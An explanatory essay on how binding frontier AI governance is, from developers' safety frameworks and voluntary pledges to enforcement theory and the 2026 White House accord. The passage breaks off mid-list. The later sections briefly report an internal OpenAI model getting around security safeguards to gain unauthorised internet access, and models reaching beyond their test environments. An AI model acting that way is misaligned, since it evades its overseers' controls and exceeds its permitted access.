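# How binding each layer of frontier AI governance is, from company promises to national-security orders

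## Six questions that show how binding a rule is

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules, promises and government powers that apply to the most capable artificial-intelligence models and the companies that build them. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers. Most of the top models come from the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations.

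Several layers of rules apply to these companies at once. A layer here is a group of rules that share a source of authority. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses the same word for parts of the technology, from data centres up to applications. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the layers are (1) the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, (2) the voluntary commitments they make to governments, (3) agreements between governments, (4) technical standards and the evaluations and audits that go with them, (5) the contract and consumer law through which a court may hold a company to its promises, (6) American state laws, (7) the statutes of the European Union and of countries such as China and South Korea, and (8) national-security powers such as procurement bans and export-control orders. This order is provisional because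 it rests on the common intuition that a promise is weaker than a statute and a statute weaker than a security order, which needs testing layer by layer.

Force here means the ability to make a developer act against its will, which is different from usefulness. A voluntary fire drill may save more lives than an unenforced fire code. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms of law for their advantages.

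### The questions

1. Whom does the rule bind, and by what act? A tenant who tells a neighbour he will keep the music down has made a promise. If his lease has a noise clause, he has signed a contract, and a city noise ordinance covers him whether he signed anything or not. A developer can stand in all of these positions on the same subject.

2. How exact is the duty? "Drive slowly" leaves room for an argument that a limit of 55 miles an hour does not. Exact is not the same as strict, though. As Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, point out, a driver who normally does 50 and takes "slowly" to mean ten below that will go slower under the vague rule. Sometimes outsiders cannot read the duty at all: the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models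 remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September.

3. Who can see a breach? Employers report wages to the tax office, so a worker who leaves them off a return will probably hear about it. Nobody reports cash tips. Much of what matters about a frontier model is closer to the tips. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes regulators who must prove non-compliance while the developer holds the data, the architecture and the training procedure. A regulator who can only query the model from outside has to judge it on a sample of its behaviour, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on the next.

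4. Who can act, and with what? A restaurant inspector may post a bad grade in the window, fine the owner or close the kitchen. A food critic who sees the same kitchen can only write about it. Most public bodies that evaluate AI models are in the critic's position: across twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of them had any power to act on their findings. The reverse also occurs. A regulator can order a system off without understanding how it works inside, as Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes.

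5. How fast? A referee's whistle stops play at once, whereas a disciplinary panel may rule weeks after the final, with the trophy already in somebody's cabinet. Developers replace their models within months, so a slow penalty can arrive when the offending product is no longer on sale.

6. Who can change or cancel the rule, and who can review its use? A parent can move bedtime over dinner. A town needs a council vote to alter its building code, and a builder who thinks the inspector misread the code can appeal. For a developer the two halves of this question work in opposite directions. Its power to rewrite a rule lets it escape the rule, while a court's power to review protects it from the authority on the other side.

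Rost also asks six questions about AI governance arrangements, but they concern whether an authority deserves to be obeyed, including its legitimacy, its accountability and whether affected people can contest a decision. An emergency order could do badly on most of them and still take a model offline the same day.

### Hard law and soft law

The questions about binding, exactness and the power to act come from the study of international law. Abbott and colleagues described how "legal" an arrangement between states is as a matter of degree, using three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, so that its conduct is subject to the general rules and procedures of law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule,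 settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. An arrangement is hard law when all three are high, or at least when obligation and delegation are, and weaker combinations are soft law.

The scheme is useful because a rule can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone to apply it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. America's Sherman Antitrust Act is vague, but it is still hard law because courts and agencies have the authority to decide what it means. Where no such body exists, Abbott and colleagues note, the actors subject to a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. A duty to take "appropriate" safety measures therefore means something quite different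 if a court decides what is appropriate than if the developer does.

Negotiators can even use precision to limit third parties' authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that a precise text may delegate little power. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1998 negotiations over an international criminal court, in which the United States pressed for exact definitions of each offence to avoid giving the court broad authority.

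The sixth question also draws on Abbott and colleagues, who borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the distinction between rules that impose duties and rules about rules, which confer the power to create, change or extinguish them. An agreement can impose a strong duty and still be easy to leave. Most arms-control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

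AI rules show the same splits. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample did not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least effect.

The theory fits frontier AI badly in some respects. It was designed for states, whereas the actor that matters here is a company that may never have been party to the agreement. Its dimensions do not include speed. It treats monitoring only as a low level of delegation, although the ability to see inside a developer may be the scarcest thing of all in AI governance. It also excludes compliance by design, because a definition that included compliance could not be used to test whether law improves it. That is a sound method, but it is not enough for predicting what a developer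 will do.

### The pyramid of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) supplies part of what is missing. It addresses an old dispute over whether companies obey only under threat or can be persuaded, and argues that a regulator should try persuasion first and punishment second. Its typical enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the wide base. If that fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator cooperates while the firm does, escalates when the firm cheats, and comes back down when the firm complies again.

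If a regulator can use only its most drastic sanction, the threat is hard to believe. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot politically use it except against extraordinary offences, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to juries that refuse to convict when they think the mandatory sentence is excessive. A very harsh law can therefore produce less enforcement than a moderate one.

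Severe sanctions may matter even when regulators rarely use them. In a study of ninety-six Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a cluster of agencies, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that persuasion works because a regulator can escalate. The theory is plausible, but the study offers only suggestive support because it could not measure which agencies achieved their goals. Answering the fourth question therefore means looking at the full range of available sanctions, including any gaps in it.

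The theory is harder to apply to AI because some of the sanctions it relies on are missing. Ayres and Braithwaite picture one agency that holds every sanction and deals with the same firms repeatedly. With frontier developers, one authority can seek a fine, another can restrict exports, and a third can stop buying, but none can count on the others to take the next step. The United States has no general licence to develop AI models, so there is none to revoke. Gradual escalation also assumes that society can tolerate the first offence, which may not be true if a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. And many governments face developers based abroad. John Braithwaite's website describes a later version of the pyramid for poor countries that struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, in which they escalate through a network. That version may be closer to the position of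 middle-sized states with AI.

### Legal force and practical force

Legal force is what an authority could compel if the developer refused and the dispute ran its full course. It often differs from practical force, which is what the developer does because of the rule.

On a Friday in June 2026, a request and a directive left two rival AI developers in much the same position. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration. It did so at the administration's request, and an executive order from earlier that month described developers' participation in such vetting as voluntary. Anthropic had taken two models offline two weeks before to comply with a directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals, and it now received permission to offer one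 of them to a small group. OpenAI may have complied because it had just seen the directive imposed on Anthropic, which would be an example of the benign big gun, but this is an inference. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Not every request will have this effect. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report of another request, meant to give the government time to secure American systems first. A request alone doesn't show whether anyone complied.

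Guidance can also have practical force. The European Commission's guidelines on AI models are not binding, and signing the accompanying code of practice is voluntary. But the guidelines carry weight because only the Commission enforces the rules they interpret, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Guidance may also soften a law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators often state or imply that a firm that followed their guidance but still broke the law will only have to fix the failure for the future. A duty that looks absolute then requires only something like due diligence in practice.

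At the other extreme, a statute can go unenforced. Ayres and Braithwaite count the American workplace-safety agency's fines above $100,000: none under Presidents Nixon and Ford, four under Carter, none in Reagan's first term and fifty-seven in his second. The agency's mission had not changed between those two terms. But people sometimes follow a rule even when its penalties go unused. Braithwaite watched nursing homes agree to costly changes in places where inspectors never prosecuted, and some managers told him they did so because it was the law.

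### What a breach costs

For a company that does weigh penalties against profits, a simple formula connects several of the questions:

expected cost of a breach = chance of detection × chance of action × size of the sanction, reduced for delay

It adapts the model that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. In the reprint, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumes that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker uses one probability, that of conviction. Splitting it in two distinguishes a regulator that cannot detect violations from one that detects them but does not act. The reduction for delay reflects that a dollar due in two years costs less than a dollar due today.

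Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could release a model one month early by skipping a required safety test. It would gain $200 million, the model's monthly profit. All the figures are invented, but the first two sanctions resemble maximum penalties in Californian and European law. The developer pays any fine after two years, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. The withdrawal lasts six months and, for simplicity, begins after the extra month.

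| Sanction (invented figures) | Size | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Expected cost | Gain from breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fine | $1 million | 50% | 40% | $0.17 million | $200 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | 50% | 40% | $99 million | $200 million |
| Forced withdrawal | $1.2 billion | 50% | 40% | $240 million | $200 million |
| Forced withdrawal, authority reluctant | $1.2 billion | 50% | 20% | $120 million | $200 million |

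Even if the fixed fine were certain and immediate, it would cost only half a percent of the gain, so the breach would still be profitable. With the turnover fine, the breach would become unprofitable if the combined chance of detection and action rose from 20 percent to just over 40 percent. Doubling the fine would have about the same effect as doubling the odds, which is why Becker thought governments would be tempted to save money on detection and raise the penalty instead. He also reported that judges commonly believe certainty deters more than severity. In his model, that is true only if offenders like risk, and nobody has shown whether frontier developers do.

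A drastic sanction deters only if the threat to use it is credible. Forced withdrawal deters in the third row but not in the fourth, where the authority is half as willing to use it. Speed matters more here than the discount rate suggests. Delaying a fine by two years reduces its present value by only 17 percent, but a withdrawal order in the first week after release would also wipe out most of the month's gain. A company that negotiates instead of complying postpones its costs and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite hold that escalating penalties can cancel that advantage, provided that holding out actually leads to harsher penalties.

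The formula leaves out reputation. Executives whose companies had been through public scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they cared deeply about their good name, even though serious financial damage was not widespread. The formula also leaves out the reactions of staff. Engineers may resign over a skipped test or tell an inspector about it, making the violation more likely to be detected and more damaging to the company. The largest omission may be the loss of a company's licence to operate, meaning an actual licence where one exists and otherwise the tolerance of government and the public. A developer that expects to need export approvals or public contracts next year has reasons to obey that don't appear in a calculation about a single month.

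## Companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer names the model capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it says it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 on April 15, 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

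Some statutes, including California's SB 53, now attach legal duties to companies' safety frameworks. Where no such statute applies, a developer that breaks its own framework faces no fine, so the formula for the expected cost of a breach gives zero. Rost calls such commitments the weakest institutional design among six AI governance arrangements, but studies them because they are what governs the most capable systems. Their force depends largely on how the developer words them and who inside the company can say no.

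### From threshold to publication

A framework starts from capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do for ordinary precautions to no longer be enough. One of Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) warns that because each developer picks its own thresholds, one company could pause over a model that another would pass as safe.

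Some thresholds are hard to define exactly. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, and the gains multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and doubling the pace gives 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be dramatically slower without it.

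The developer then evaluates the model to see whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic used to specify the tests in advance. Because its most accurate tests kept changing, it switched in October 2024 to requiring an overall case that a model is far enough below the threshold, which left more to judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI-research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

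OpenAI went through a similar process in public with a model called Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

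When a model crosses a threshold, the company's framework calls for safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level, a designation that brought stronger safeguard requirements.

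The last two steps are the decision and its publication. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes its case through numbered claims, such as that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is very unlikely. It includes a section on limitations and another in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment. OpenAI bases its release decisions on reports about capabilities and safeguards, which it has also promised to publish.

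### Who decides and who can rewrite the rules

Developers essentially report to their own internal bodies, as Ayobami observes. At Google DeepMind, for example, the AGI Safety Council reviews how staff implement the framework. Management also controls the people who do the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

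At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can take effect the day it is published. The company has issued nine versions, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

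Some of these changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but it also required Anthropic to disclose where it had cut something from the public version.

A developer can respond to a breach by changing the rule, as Anthropic did in 2024. Reviewing its first year under its safety policy, the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It explained that the extra days had allowed better testing, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months. It also found that some tests had not been designed to show a required sixfold safety margin, and replaced that requirement with a more general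 one. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, but a rule does not constrain a developer that can loosen it after each breach.

OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework while using it to judge Astra. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, eleven days after the first notice about the model. OpenAI's post of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, pointed to Astra and to a security incident involving the company's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was also introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, so there is no reason to assume that it meant to loosen the framework, but it was still free to choose whether to loosen or tighten it.

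### The promise to pause

The best-known commitment in any of these documents was Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this promise was in the first version of the company's policy. The rule remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, which allowed the company to deploy or even store a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete.

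Even then, the framework allowed exceptions. If Anthropic could not implement the safeguards immediately, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Ayobami also points to a footnote in version 2.1 under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or approached a threshold without adequate protection.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its safety framework, on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safety standards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also drops the general promise to pause, leaving promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. It adds duties to publish Risk Reports and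 a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets it will grade itself against, and says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. A second reason is that Anthropic found it too rigid to list in advance the controls required for future models.

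The change caused an argument about what Anthropic had originally promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity stresses that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. On this view, readers who thought Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself were mistaken. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the piece replies that the old text was perfectly clear about when Anthropic would pause. The critic argues that Anthropic could have written that the promise depended on other companies if it did, and calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

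The insider is right that Anthropic could always amend the promise, and the footnote shows that the conditions were not new. But I think the promise mattered mostly because an employee or a journalist could point to the old text and argue that the company had broken it. Damage to reputation is the main sanction for this kind of document, and it's much harder to shame a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn.

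What remains of the promise is in the clauses about competitors. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has a model past the AI-research threshold and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained catastrophic risk. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

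Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which may well be the usual situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). However, Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

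OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). This clause can remove duties, whereas Anthropic's current clauses add them when rivals are careful or far behind.

Constantin reports that Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the framework's original design, meeting that threshold would have meant adequate safeguards or a pause. Under version 3.4, it means more work on security and monitoring, and an outside review if the company cuts important information from the public Risk Report.

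### Who inside the company could stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision and then inform the board and the Trust. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is probably the policy's strongest internal check, because it covers the excuse that competition makes most tempting. Its weakness is that the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy.

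The Trust also has power outside the policy, but it works more slowly. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the Trust elects a majority of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the founders to put profit before safety, or safety before profit. The Trust could replace directors who ignored a serious risk, but electing new directors is a poor way to stop a release planned for the following week, and the value of this power depends on trustees being willing to oppose the people who run the company.

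Employees may be the more practical check. Anthropic lets them report possible violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 people read the unredacted reports, so it would be hard to hide that a public version was misleading. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

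OpenAI has given undertakings to state attorneys general as well, which puts part of its internal governance within reach of public officials.

### What the companies have done

In April 2026, Anthropic held its model Claude Mythos Preview back from general release, although no law required it to. That same month, version 3.1 of its policy had made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it. The decision is good evidence that a developer can restrain itself voluntarily, but weaker evidence that the framework was the reason.

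Both leading American developers slowed down again later in the year. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In November, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

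Anthropic's motives for the delay are hard to separate. The company called it proactive, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it came amid mounting criticism. Protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters that month, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that restraint can hurt a developer less than the race argument assumes.

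The same announcement gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. For a law covering everyone, Amodei proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

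Companies' safety practices have also failed at times. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, which normally describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests, even though it had committed to reporting such information publicly. Ayobami points out that this left the public with no assurance that Google had run the tests before release. A test can make a dangerous model look harmless if it doesn't bring out the model's full ability, and Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for doing so, such as letting the model reason step by step.

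Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal, which Anthropic set and assessed itself, was to build an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compare the results with those of outside bounty hunters.

Comparing totals of these cases would be a mistake because companies announce their delays, whereas outsiders can usually detect a skipped test only if an expected document is missing.

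### How to spot a weak clause

Wording gives a reader a fair idea of how much a clause can demand.

| Commitment | Developer | What to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "May" adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system | OpenAI | The company has a permission, and it judges when the condition holds |
| Will take "appropriate and proportional" action on a confirmed violation | Anthropic | Nobody outside can tell what action is due |
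| Will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it missed it | Anthropic | A sincere attempt is enough |
| Rates a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Meta | A model may not count if a rival's gives the same help |
| Will share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees | Anthropic | An insider can check the number |

The Meta wording, taken from the version that Ayobami quotes, could work as a competitor clause without mentioning competitors. Omissions also affect how binding a framework is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the 2025 version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

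A clause that names no decision-maker is another warning sign, since no particular person is responsible if nothing happens. A company's right to amend the framework unilaterally and without notice is also a warning sign, because it weakens even the precise clauses.

It also helps to check which document contains a promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise addresses its statutory duties in separate compliance documents. A promise in a company's voluntary framework may therefore be missing from the document that regulators read.

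### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? Only the developer that published it, through its own announcement.
2. How exact is the duty? Often exact about procedure, such as deadlines and who receives a report. The safety standard itself is much looser: Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a risk is contained.
3. Who can see a breach? Mainly employees and, at Anthropic, the Trust. Outsiders can notice a missing report but can rarely check a misleading one.
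4. Who can act, and with what? Management can stop a release, and a board can overrule or replace management. Everyone else has publicity, resignation or the choice of another supplier, unless a statute or a court gives them more.
5. How fast? Within a day if management wants to act. If it doesn't, there may be no deadline at all.
6. Who can change or review the rule? The developer can change it, at Anthropic with a board vote and no advance notice. No outside body has to approve the change.

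## Pledges companies make to governments

Developers can also make safety promises to governments. No law requires these pledges, and breaking one carries no penalty in itself. But a government that believes a developer has broken its pledge can respond in other ways, such as delaying a contract or supporting a bill. Frontier developers have made three main pledges of this kind: to the Biden White House in 2023, to the governments behind the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026.

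### The 2023 White House commitments

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July, those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

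The sixteen companies made eight commitments. On product safety, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and other companies. On security, they promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. On public trust, they promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research AI's harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

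The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release its best model without the pledge applying to it. The September text closed this gap by comparing a new model with the signatory's own most advanced one.

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The pledges outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. This durability is modest, since a new president has little reason to cancel a pledge that has no legal effect.

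### Whether the companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most thorough check. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored all sixteen companies on every indicator. A company earned a point if its own public documents, published by December 31, 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

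| Group | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| The 7 that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The 8 that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |
| The 6 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 74% |
| The 10 non-members | 41% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest. The July signatories scored higher on average than the September ones, probably more because of the kinds of companies in each group than because they committed earlier. Several of the September signatories largely do not develop models, so some of the promises hardly suited them. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, scored 37 percent, which is below the September average, although one company is limited evidence that signing early mattered less.

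Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure matches the individual scores, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators and two other companies met one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have acted without disclosing it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. Silence about how they protect model weights can even be prudent, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. Silence is harder to excuse on rewards for reporting flaws, where the average was 34 percent and eight companies scored zero, because few people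 will report flaws for a reward they don't know about.

Other scores are probably too generous. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company undercut it elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

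The commitments are vague, which makes it hard to judge whether companies kept them. The two scorers, working from the same documents, initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, and ambiguous wording was a main cause. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies would do that anyway to sell their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

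Evidence since 2024 is more piecemeal. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which was a lapse in public reporting. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached beyond test environments. The companies had promised this sort of openness in 2023, but the incidents suggest that their internal controls were weaker than the pledges implied.

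The 2023 commitments set up no monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months later.

### Seoul and the first deadline

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised something easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, including developers from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

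Many companies published their frameworks on time. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the Paris summit, and an update from Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that a pledge can get companies to act if it specifies a document and a date.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company judges itself against its own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and governments had no procedure under the Seoul commitments for objecting.

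### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories in 2023, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

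The accord is a single page plus signatures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it asks each company for:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
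2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
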